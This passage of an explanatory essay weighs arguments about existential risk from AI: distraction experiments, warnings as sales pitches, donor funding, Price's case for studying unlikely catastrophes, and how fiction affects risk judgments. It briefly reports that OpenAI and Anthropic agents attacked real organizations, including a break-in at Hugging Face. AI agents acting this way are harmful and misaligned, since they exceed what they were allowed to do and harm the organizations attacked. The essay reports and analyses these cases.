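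One result favors the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The drop was nearly 5 per cent of the scale's range, which is not trivial given that ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 7 per cent in the first experiment. But it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. The third experiment was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated statements of every kind, while those in the second rated one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

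Some readers have treated the result as final. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes spoke more cautiously in a press release from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

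The experiments also make distraction hard to detect, because a participant can give extinction and biased software the same high rating, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. The first two experiments did ask for rankings, which force a choice, but the article's test of distraction is based on the ratings. Participants also saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from several years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it does not settle how institutions set agendas, distribute money and choose experts. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

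Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI policy, report that campaigns centered on existential risk have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, talk of extinction probably draws little public concern away from present harms, though it could still take up much of an official's time.

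### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues judge the effect on institutions by what politicians did after the warnings of 2023. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that year covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialized systems that might be just as disruptive. These decisions are poor evidence that fear of future AI dominated lawmaking.

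The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better, because it did emphasize existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally focuses on global dangers, as a climate summit spends more time on warming than on local air pollution. Their reply explains why the summit emphasized existential risk, but ministers still spent some of their limited time there on that subject.

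Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 study from an online forum for effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, and many of its members worry about existential risk. The study's author, who works on AI policy and admits to leaning toward that view, used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. More searches about existential risk were associated with moderately fewer about copyright and moderately more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

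The study found that the Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and to Gebru's institute in August 2023, a few months after the warnings made headlines. But grants often take months to arrange, so the foundation may have decided on these before the warnings could influence it. The study acknowledges this, and also that its statistical model probably omits relevant causes.

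Interest in all AI topics grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so attention to biased software could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. A list of laws that passed can't settle the question either, because it leaves out any bills that nobody had time to write. A better test would follow something with a fixed total, such as one committee's hearing time or one foundation's annual AI budget, and check whether the share for present harms fell as the share for existential risk rose.

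The political evidence is also becoming dated. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). Critics expected the warnings to produce this kind of law about future systems. The bill would count as a distraction only if Congress gave up some measure against present harms in order to pursue it.

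### Danger as a sales pitch

A company that says its product might end humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Investors and customers will pay for a powerful product, and governments may ask the company for advice because it seems to understand the danger. Serazio (2026) describes the warnings this way in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment.

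Bender and Hanna call people who fear AI and people who promote it "two sides of the same coin" because both expect AI to become powerful and autonomous (*The AI Con*, quoted in Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, 2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru attributes a political motive to executives, who she says present faulty systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

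Some events fit her account. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary promises to reduce risks. Hanna and Bender call those promises "toothless". Rules about hypothetical systems would also suit a company that wanted the government to leave its current products alone.

The evidence that warnings bring in money is much weaker. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that many academics with nothing to sell signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Phillips, who writes from the political left, accepts that the industry exaggerates but still thinks the danger is real. Warnings that could lead to a permanent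 ban on superintelligence would also be an unlikely way to sell AI.

They also cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, and take it as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company might welcome vague talk about future machines while suppressing specific complaints about current ones, so the example weakens the marketing claim less than they suggest. The 2026 disclosures are harder to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their own agents had attacked real organizations, which may have made the agents look powerful but also made the companies look careless.

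A company can also benefit from a warning that its executives sincerely believe. Richards and colleagues believe that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere but have not considered the side effects, and executives might be just as sincere. Evidence that executives profit from their warnings is a good reason to look for testimony from people who don't, such as Turing and Wiener, who gave their warnings before there was an AI industry to promote.

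### Who paid for the research

The claim about donors is that they helped make the warning respectable. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), Gebru wrote that effective altruism was "driving the research agenda" in AI. In a later paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named the backers of a wider group of ideologies whose followers look forward to a technological utopia. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists eight current or former billionaires, among them Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and credits them together with tens of billions of dollars.

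That list combines people with opposite views of the warning. Andreessen has ridiculed it, and Musk and Altman run companies that build AI. Much of the money is therefore weak evidence of who paid for research on existential risk. Grba (2025) makes the narrower claim in *Insidious Imaginaries* that existential risk studies became an established academic field in the first two decades of this century while attracting funding from the technology sector.

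Money can make a belief look better supported than it is, even if nobody falsifies anything. Donors who fear extinction pay for institutes, fellowships and conferences. These attract people who already share the fear, who then review and cite one another's work, and to outsiders the result looks like an independent body of research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes something similar, arguing that the field sustains itself because building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, for example through web forums and career advice.

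Donors also have unusually little chance to discover that they are wrong. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can count malaria cases, but *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* notes that some of the dangers these donors address may appear only in the future, which limits feedback about what works. It adds that the donors focus more on technical problems than social ones. That preference could influence which solutions look serious, even if the donors have judged the danger correctly.

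Advocates of the warning can reply that every researcher has to persuade some funder. Gebru's institute has received grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and nobody takes this as evidence that wrongful arrests don't happen. Gebru and colleagues complained in 2023 that academics in AI are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", which would cast doubt on researchers on both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the essay against making extinction a priority with three others, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg argued for concentrating on current problems while he ran global affairs at Meta. On the other side, Risto Uuk, who helped write the most detailed reply to the distraction argument, works for the Future of Life Institute.

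The reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because the number of funders matters. If a few like-minded donors pay for most of a field's work, a mistaken assumption can survive for years, whereas a skeptic in a field with many funders can usually find one willing to pay for a challenge. Still, donors explain the field's growth better than they explain the belief in AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google, not at a donor's institute, and said he left in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. If donor money were the main source of the concern, the concern should be rare among AI researchers who never received any, and surveys of the whole profession can help check whether it is.

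## The case for investigating unlikely catastrophes

People can think that AI will probably never threaten human survival and still want scientists to find out whether it could. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has defended this position at length. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Catastrophic dangers from new technologies are rare and poorly documented, so anyone who looks for them has to speculate.
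2. Speculation costs scientists standing among their colleagues, which discourages them from looking.
3. Wrongly dismissing a true warning of catastrophe could be extremely costly.
4. When the stakes are high, science should therefore require less evidence before it pays attention to a claim.

Price calls the conclusion "High stakes/low bar", meaning that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. A scientist doesn't have to believe in a danger to study it, and could spend a year on one she thinks has a one in fifty chance of being real.

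In the first premise, Price accepts much of what critics mean when they call the AI warning speculation, but he disagrees with them about what should follow from it. To support the second, he cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who won a Nobel prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, an idea other scientists had shunned for years. He admits that far more fringe proposals were never vindicated, and that scientists usually sort the good ones from the bad if they have enough time. Ulcer patients still got their treatment after the delay, but a late answer about a catastrophe might be useless.

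### The emergency room and the court

The third premise depends on inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm the error would do. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, explains it by comparing an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because a patient sent home with a heart attack could die. Courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

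Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Most people would want doctors to test all 100, even though 95 would turn out to be false alarms. But it would be outrageous for a court to convict 100 defendants if only 5 were guilty. The probability is 5 per cent in both cases, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh the consequences of their mistakes, as everyone else has to.

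Price argues that high stakes shift the burden of proof. A ship's captain who hears that there may be icebergs ahead should slow down unless he has good reason to believe there are none. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price adds the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency estimated the real risk at about 1 in 100.

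Price applies the same reasoning to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against "fearmongering narratives" about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and other leading researchers had raised the concern, and Price argues that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty that such high stakes require. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically argues against existential risk from AI, and name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. But this shortage is weak evidence that the risk is real, because people who think an idea is nonsense rarely spend years refuting it.

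### How a subject becomes untouchable

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term boundary-work for the ways scientists mark some claims and people as outside science. Scientists need boundary-work because journal editors don't have time to review every design for a perpetual-motion machine. Price accepts that it usually helps science, but he worries about what he calls a reputation trap, a subject so discredited that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing too.

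His example is cold fusion. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, in palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Their main evidence was more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed, and within months the subject was disreputable.

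*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes how cold fusion's disgrace sustained itself. It relies partly on a 1994 account by the physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides. Refereed journals almost never published papers on cold fusion, so the work missed criticism that might have improved it. Researchers in the field felt besieged and seldom criticized one another, for fear of giving outsiders more ammunition. "In these circumstances, crackpots flourish," Goodstein wrote. The field got worse as a result, and its poor quality then seemed to justify excluding it.

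Words such as "crank", "crackpot" and "pseudoscience" help to keep people out of scientific debate. Price calls them epistemic slurs, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Josh Habgood-Coote. If a researcher is told that her heat measurements are unreliable, she can check her instruments and reply. Better measurements won't help much if she is called a crank, because the word gives other people a reason not to read them. Someone who couldn't follow the scientific argument can also easily use the word.

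In 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. He admired the confidence of two scientists who turned out to be wrong: Lord Kelvin, who had dismissed the whole of geology because of his calculation of the Sun's age, and Ernest Rutherford, who had called practical atomic energy "moonshine".

The label "science fiction" can work the same way when critics use it to mean that serious people shouldn't bother with AI risk. But people with bad ideas can also complain of a reputation trap, and Price's theory gives no way to tell them from people with good ones. He tells readers who think him "flakey" but haven't studied the evidence that their reaction is a symptom of the trap, which comes close to making his view immune to criticism. Some of those readers may have good reasons to trust the physicists who did study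 the evidence.

### Cold fusion as a test

Price chose cold fusion because a cheap, clean source of energy would be so valuable that wrongly dismissing one could do great harm. He proposed a 5 per cent chance of being real as the threshold for serious attention. He thought this was generous to his critics, and he was confident that cold fusion met it.

His critics put the chance much lower. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) objected that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Messinger and colleagues respond to a different objection, that attempts to replicate the result failed. They argue that most of the 1989 experiments were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their work. The two men reportedly found excess heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of their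 electrodes, while a well-known failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested only one. At that rate, a single test would find nothing at least 80 per cent of the time even if the effect were real.

If the effect appears only sometimes and for unknown reasons, its supporters can explain away any failure. Norman Ramsey, a Nobel-winning physicist who co-chaired the US energy department's 1989 review, made this point in a preamble he insisted on adding to its report. Critics who call the AI warning untestable make a similar complaint.

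Google funded the best-known attempt to settle whether cold fusion is real, spending about $10 million from 2015 on some 12 projects involving about 30 researchers. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect, but did not rule it out completely because the researchers had not managed to create the conditions that supporters consider most favorable. The work did produce instruments that measure heat reliably under extreme conditions, and new knowledge about metals that absorb a lot of hydrogen. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) still described cold fusion as a claim without reproducible experimental evidence.

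Price had also bet several critics, at long odds, that one of two inventors, Andrea Rossi or Robert Godes, would produce evidence within three years that his device more likely than not generated substantial excess heat. In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had failed and that there was evidence of dishonesty, but he thought Godes's company had very probably succeeded. A few months later three judges, all physicists, decided against Price on both inventors.

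The bets required a probability above 50 per cent, ten times the bar for attention, so losing them does not show that cold fusion fell below that bar. Price says the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that it cleared the lower bar. The losses count more against his reading of the evidence. He began by arguing that an unlikely idea deserved a look and came to think it was probably true. Even after losing, he was at least 80 per cent confident in the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that was developing industrial boilers with a partner. The Japanese business press reported that the company planned to sell them from 2023. In January 2026 he and his co-authors still described a working prototype reactor as something that might happen.

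Price also defends the 5 per cent figure with a second energy department review, from 2004. One of its 18 reviewers, or just over 5 per cent, found the evidence for cold fusion completely convincing, and a third found it at least partly convincing. But the share of experts who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true. If it were, one convinced reviewer on a panel of that size would be enough to put any claim above the threshold.

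The later funding supports Price's argument better than the physics does. In 2020 the European Union awarded almost €10 million to two cold fusion projects, one of which cited Google's involvement in its official description. In 2022 ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for early-stage research, awarded about $10 million to eight projects. Messinger and Metzler belong to one of the funded teams. Google's search had found no cold fusion, so the new money can hardly have been a response to success. It seems more likely that Google had made the subject respectable enough to fund, which suggests that its reputation had been keeping at least some money away.

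Research in this area has produced some interesting physics. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (2025) describes an experiment that fired deuterium nuclei into thin palladium and titanium foils and detected the particles that fusion releases. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, reports an experiment suggesting that the surrounding material affects how deuterium fuses. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed something quite different, that fusion produced surplus heat at room temperature. The evidence in the 2025 paper is fusion products, and its lowest collision energy, 250 electronvolts, is roughly ten thousand times the thermal energy of a particle at room temperature. This record made a few million dollars for research a reasonable gamble, but it did not justify confidence in a new source of energy.

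### Too many warnings

Price anticipates the objection that his principle would "prohibit almost anything" if somebody imagined a large enough disaster. A 5 per cent threshold would exclude most far-fetched claims, but he used that figure for a missed opportunity. For human extinction he suggests a much stricter comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Nobody can tell a 1 in 10 million chance from a 1 in a billion chance when the event has never happened, so a threshold that low would include nearly every catastrophe anyone could describe.

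He replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". The second point answers the objection for AI only if those estimates deserve some trust. The first is in tension with his wish to protect mavericks. He supports the AI warning by citing Russell's standing, including an invitation to give the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Reputation is a sensible guide when there are too many claims to examine, and it helps the AI warning because many of the people who give it are eminent. But an equally true warning from an unknown engineer would still have trouble getting a hearing.

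False alarms also have downsides. In his early writing on cold fusion, Price described the downside of a false positive as some wasted time and money. Messinger and colleagues recognize that it could have been worse, since a long public research program that led nowhere would have embarrassed its funders and damaged trust in science. *Nature* had particular reason to be careful, because nine months before the 1989 announcement it had published results that seemed to support homeopathy and been heavily criticized for it. David Ball (2019), in *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative* (not Philip Ball, the critic of AI warnings), argues that substantial funding for discredited work lends credibility to fringe science, and asks whether studies of a flat earth will be next.

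A false alarm about AI could frighten people for nothing and make them less willing to believe the next warning. These harms grow with the size and publicity of the response, so a few research grants risk less than a national campaign. Similarly, an emergency room can tolerate false alarms only because most of its tests are quick. If it gave every resident of the city a full heart examination, it would have no time left for the patients with chest pain.

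### Study and restriction

The emergency room example also shows why a case for studying a risk is not a case for restrictions. A suspected heart attack justifies a blood test but not open-heart surgery, because surgery can kill a healthy patient. Doctors need stronger evidence before they give a more dangerous treatment.

To justify a research grant on existential risk from AI, someone has to show that the danger is not negligible, that the research could teach us something about it, and that the money would not clearly do more good elsewhere. A law like Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence needs much more justification. Its supporters have to show that the danger is probable enough to outweigh the ban's downsides, that the ban would reduce the danger, and that no milder rule would do nearly as well. Someone could accept everything Price says about attention and still reject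 the ban on any of these grounds.

In his cold fusion example, the danger was missing something good, and he remarks that hungry sailors can die by missing an island as well as by hitting an iceberg. Advanced AI might also bring great benefits, such as new medicines or the clean energy he hoped for, and a ban could prevent them. Opponents of a ban can therefore appeal to high stakes too. A modest research grant carries little risk of this kind, so the low bar supports research much more clearly than prohibition.

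Price does not always distinguish between studying a risk and restricting the activity that might cause it. The *Challenger* engineers wanted NASA to postpone a launch, which is a restriction. They had a strong case, because they knew the component and the weather forecast, and waiting for a warmer day would have been a small loss compared with seven lives. People disagree widely about how much would be lost in a long pause in AI development and whether rival countries would observe it.

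The best reply from advocates of restrictions is that research may take too long. Waiting for results would also be risky if developers could build something uncontrollable before researchers knew how to recognize it. This is a serious argument for acting early, but it requires a forecast of how fast AI and safety research will each advance. The case for investigating even unlikely catastrophes does not provide that forecast.

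### Choosing what to fund

Price ends with four recommendations for science:

1. Make Douglas's point about the cost of errors as familiar as "correlation is not causation", with a slogan such as "High stakes/low bar".
2. Teach scientists and their institutions how reputation traps work, so that they can question their own reactions.
3. Discourage epistemic slurs, much as some philosophy departments now have guidelines for respectful discussion after talks.
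4. Practice epistemic humility, which means remembering that one's own firm beliefs may be wrong and paying attention to people who are closer to the evidence.

The slogan would help a funder keep AI risk under consideration, but not choose between two proposals about dangers that could each kill billions. The second and third recommendations would get applicants a fairer hearing whether they were right or wrong. Only the fourth requires information that differs from one claim to another. Price challenges people who dismiss a subject to say what they know that the better-placed observers don't. A funder could ask the critics of each proposal the same question.

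The people closest to a subject often chose it because they believe in it, so the answers would need careful handling. Price trusted the tests of Godes's reactors partly because the tester, Francis Tanzella, worked at a laboratory with more than 75 person-years of experience in measuring heat. The three physicists who judged the bets were not persuaded. A funder who worries that a few like-minded donors support much of AI safety research has the same reason to want independent judges.

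ARPA-E's plan for cold fusion is more practical than any of the four. The agency proposed to pay first for at least one experiment that worked on demand and convinced outside scientists, and to support wider research only if that succeeded. It also favored measuring radiation over heat, because heat is easier to misread and does not directly indicate a nuclear reaction. Price's bets had similar virtues, since they set a deadline, a standard of evidence and a panel of judges in advance.

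The AI warning would do better than cold fusion in a first stage of this kind. When ARPA-E began planning in 2021, more than thirty years after the original announcement, cold fusion still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. In 2026, Anthropic was able to reproduce its model's harmful behavior by recreating a faulty security test. Outside researchers with access to such a model could try to repeat that result, find its cause and test possible remedies without first agreeing on the chance of extinction.

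## Whether resemblance to fiction tells us anything about a risk

Rejecting any danger that sounds like a film is a useful test only if imaginary dangers resemble fiction more often than real ones do. A funder with many proposals might prefer this test to a staged experiment because it is quicker. It has some basis, since some people do get their fears from films and most film plots never come true.

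### How much a resemblance should count

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a new fact should change someone's confidence in a claim. If R means that a danger is real, and F that it had a forerunner in fiction, the rule is:

P(R given F) = P(F given R) × P(R) ÷ [P(F given R) × P(R) + P(F given not R) × P(not R)]

Suppose a committee receives 1,000 proposed dangers, of which 10 per cent are real. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the real dangers and 90 per cent of the imaginary ones had fictional forerunners. These figures are invented, and they give the following counts:

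| | Fictional forerunner | No forerunner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Imaginary dangers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |
| Share that are real | about 7% | about 31% | 10% |

If the committee learns that a danger appeared in fiction first, it should lower the probability from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent, so the resemblance is only weak evidence against the danger. By the same figures, it should raise the probability to about 31 per cent if no storyteller ever thought of the danger. People who dismiss warnings for sounding like films rarely make this upward adjustment for other warnings.

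A danger's resemblance to fiction would cut the probability that it is real from 10 per cent to 1 per cent only if imaginary dangers resembled fiction eleven times as often as real ones. If 90 per cent of imaginary dangers resembled fiction, only about 8 per cent of real ones could. That is hard to believe, because novelists and film-makers have already used real dangers such as plague, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. If the two rates were equal, the resemblance would leave the probability at 10 per cent.

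The closeness of the resemblance also matters. Hundreds of stories share the broad idea of machines that escape control, so a risk that matches fiction only in that respect means little. A closer match deserves more suspicion. The prediction in the journal article that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality looks more like something borrowed from fiction than Norbert Wiener's bottle factory does.

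Even if someone fears AI only because of a film, discarding that reason just returns their estimate of the risk to what it was before they saw the film. Resemblance to fiction is at best a clue to whether good evidence exists, so it is of little further use to a reviewer who has examined the arguments and experiments.

### Why detailed stories persuade

Two events can never be more probable together than either is alone. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily a story produces it. In April 1982 they asked 245 students in Canada to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 per cent. The other half estimated the probability of a Californian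 earthquake that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent, although the first question covered every flood in the second and many others.

Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and their average was 0.47 per cent.

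No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may also have reminded people of a likely route to a break that the others had overlooked. If so, the group with the shorter question guessed too low, and a good story might correct that error. But people rate the more detailed option as more probable even when they see both. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 per cent of 115 students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In a dice game with a $25 prize, 65 per cent of those playing for real money chose a sequence that was necessarily less likely than another on offer.

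Adding a motive has a similar effect. In one group of students who read about a smuggler under police investigation, 23 per cent ranked "killed one of his employees" as more likely than drug addiction. In another group, whose version added that he did it to stop the man from talking to the police, 50 per cent did. Films about murderous machines usually supply a cause, a motive and an outcome, so they can make a takeover seem more likely than it is.

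Serious scenarios can mislead in the same way. An account of how AI kills everyone, with a date and a weapon, must be less probable than the general claim that people lose control of AI, yet it may be more convincing. Gary Marcus has asked people who warn of this risk for this kind of account. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, which would answer part of his challenge. But they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

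They also found that imagining a scenario can make a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is. People can easily picture the plan succeeding through a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that each seem improbable. If ten safeguards must all work, and each is independent and 95 per cent reliable, the plan succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. If any one of the ten would be enough, failure would be extremely rare. Reassuring stories in which engineers fix each problem as it appears therefore need the same scrutiny as frightening ones.

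### Films as data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI, has complained about science fiction for almost two decades. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brought up advanced AI, people responded with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. They treated the stories as historical cases, as though the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though few believed the stories were prophecies.

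Storytellers choose events for their drama. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. Such an ending may be more likely than a heroic victory over robot soldiers, but it would be dull to watch. A novelist also has to choose one future and fill in its details, and can't leave them uncertain where the evidence runs out. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of carrying a crowbar.

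Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that people who start from a film let it determine which question they ask. The future could go in enormously many ways, and a person needs a great deal of evidence just to single out one of them as worth considering. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has singled one out without that evidence. The film also leads people to picture a long war between two armies, and makes them less likely to ask how many kinds of artificial mind engineers could build. Yudkowsky caught himself making a related mistake. In an argument about brain implants, he defended describing a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as "crippled" by lost hardware, then realized that there were no facts about the man beyond what Vinge had written.

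The argument rules out fiction as evidence for either side, whether an advocate cites HAL 9000 as a machine that resisted shutdown or a critic cites a silly film as a warning that proved false. The essay is weaker on psychology. Yudkowsky suggests that a two-hour film could badly damage a viewer's judgment, but he reasons from the effects of briefly glimpsed words and doesn't test films.

### Experiments on viewers and voters

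In a 2018 study, which they summarized for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction influences attitudes to autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, tested whether the label "killer robots" changed people's views, and asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered the question about films and series before giving their views on the weapons, and half answered it afterwards.

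Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The experiment controlled the order of the questions but not what people had watched, so the general link between viewing and opposition may reflect the kind of person who enjoys science fiction. Killer robots are also an imperfect stand-in for AI that escapes control, because their makers intend them to kill.

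Other experiments found effects that had little to do with fear of machines. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Appel and co-authors found that people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood humanoids more clearly than people who watched a different film. This clearer understanding was indirectly linked to more openness toward the technology. A literature review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends strongly on context.

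Interviews help explain why the effects are uneven. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. They asked the students to imagine good and bad futures, and separately asked what they expected to happen. Fifty students mentioned science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, while their good futures were often little more than smart homes and robots that wash dishes. But most thought the films exaggerated real problems, and placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away.

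Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. Their interviews make this plausible, since a few students had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more optimistic about AI. To find out how often resemblance lowers belief in a danger, researchers would need to describe the same danger to similar groups, with and without a reminder of a film.

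In an informal poll of about 570 Americans, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that reading an argument for AI risk raised people's estimates of extinction or severe disempowerment by only about 1.3 percentage points on average. In an earlier round, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. Such small shifts in opinion are weak evidence about the quality of an argument.

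*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2024 student project in which 1,794 people in three countries read a short story about an AI risk. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that gave statistics. The researchers recommend vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in an invented future rather than taken from the news. This shows that an invented event can be more compelling than real ones, but it doesn't prove that people prefer fiction, because nerve gas is frightening whether the story is true or not.

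A real event seemed to matter more than statements by AI executives in one set of focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions the firm ran with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced those statements with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and people took the catastrophic risks much more seriously. They also began to mention films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*.

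Resemblance to fiction evidently did not stop these people from believing a documented case. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and the second script also acknowledged that the risk sounded like Hollywood. There is also the opposite danger that a vivid break-in may persuade listeners of the risk of extinction, for which it is much weaker evidence.

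People can also believe a risk is real without treating it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. The voters may have been thinking of a distant future, like the students in Budapest, or may have thought they could do nothing about it. Audiences drawn to the subject are very different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk in March 2026 on Yudkowsky's co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate afterwards was a 70 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues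 unimpeded. Because these people chose to attend, their answers are a poor guide to how the argument affects anyone else.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Wells

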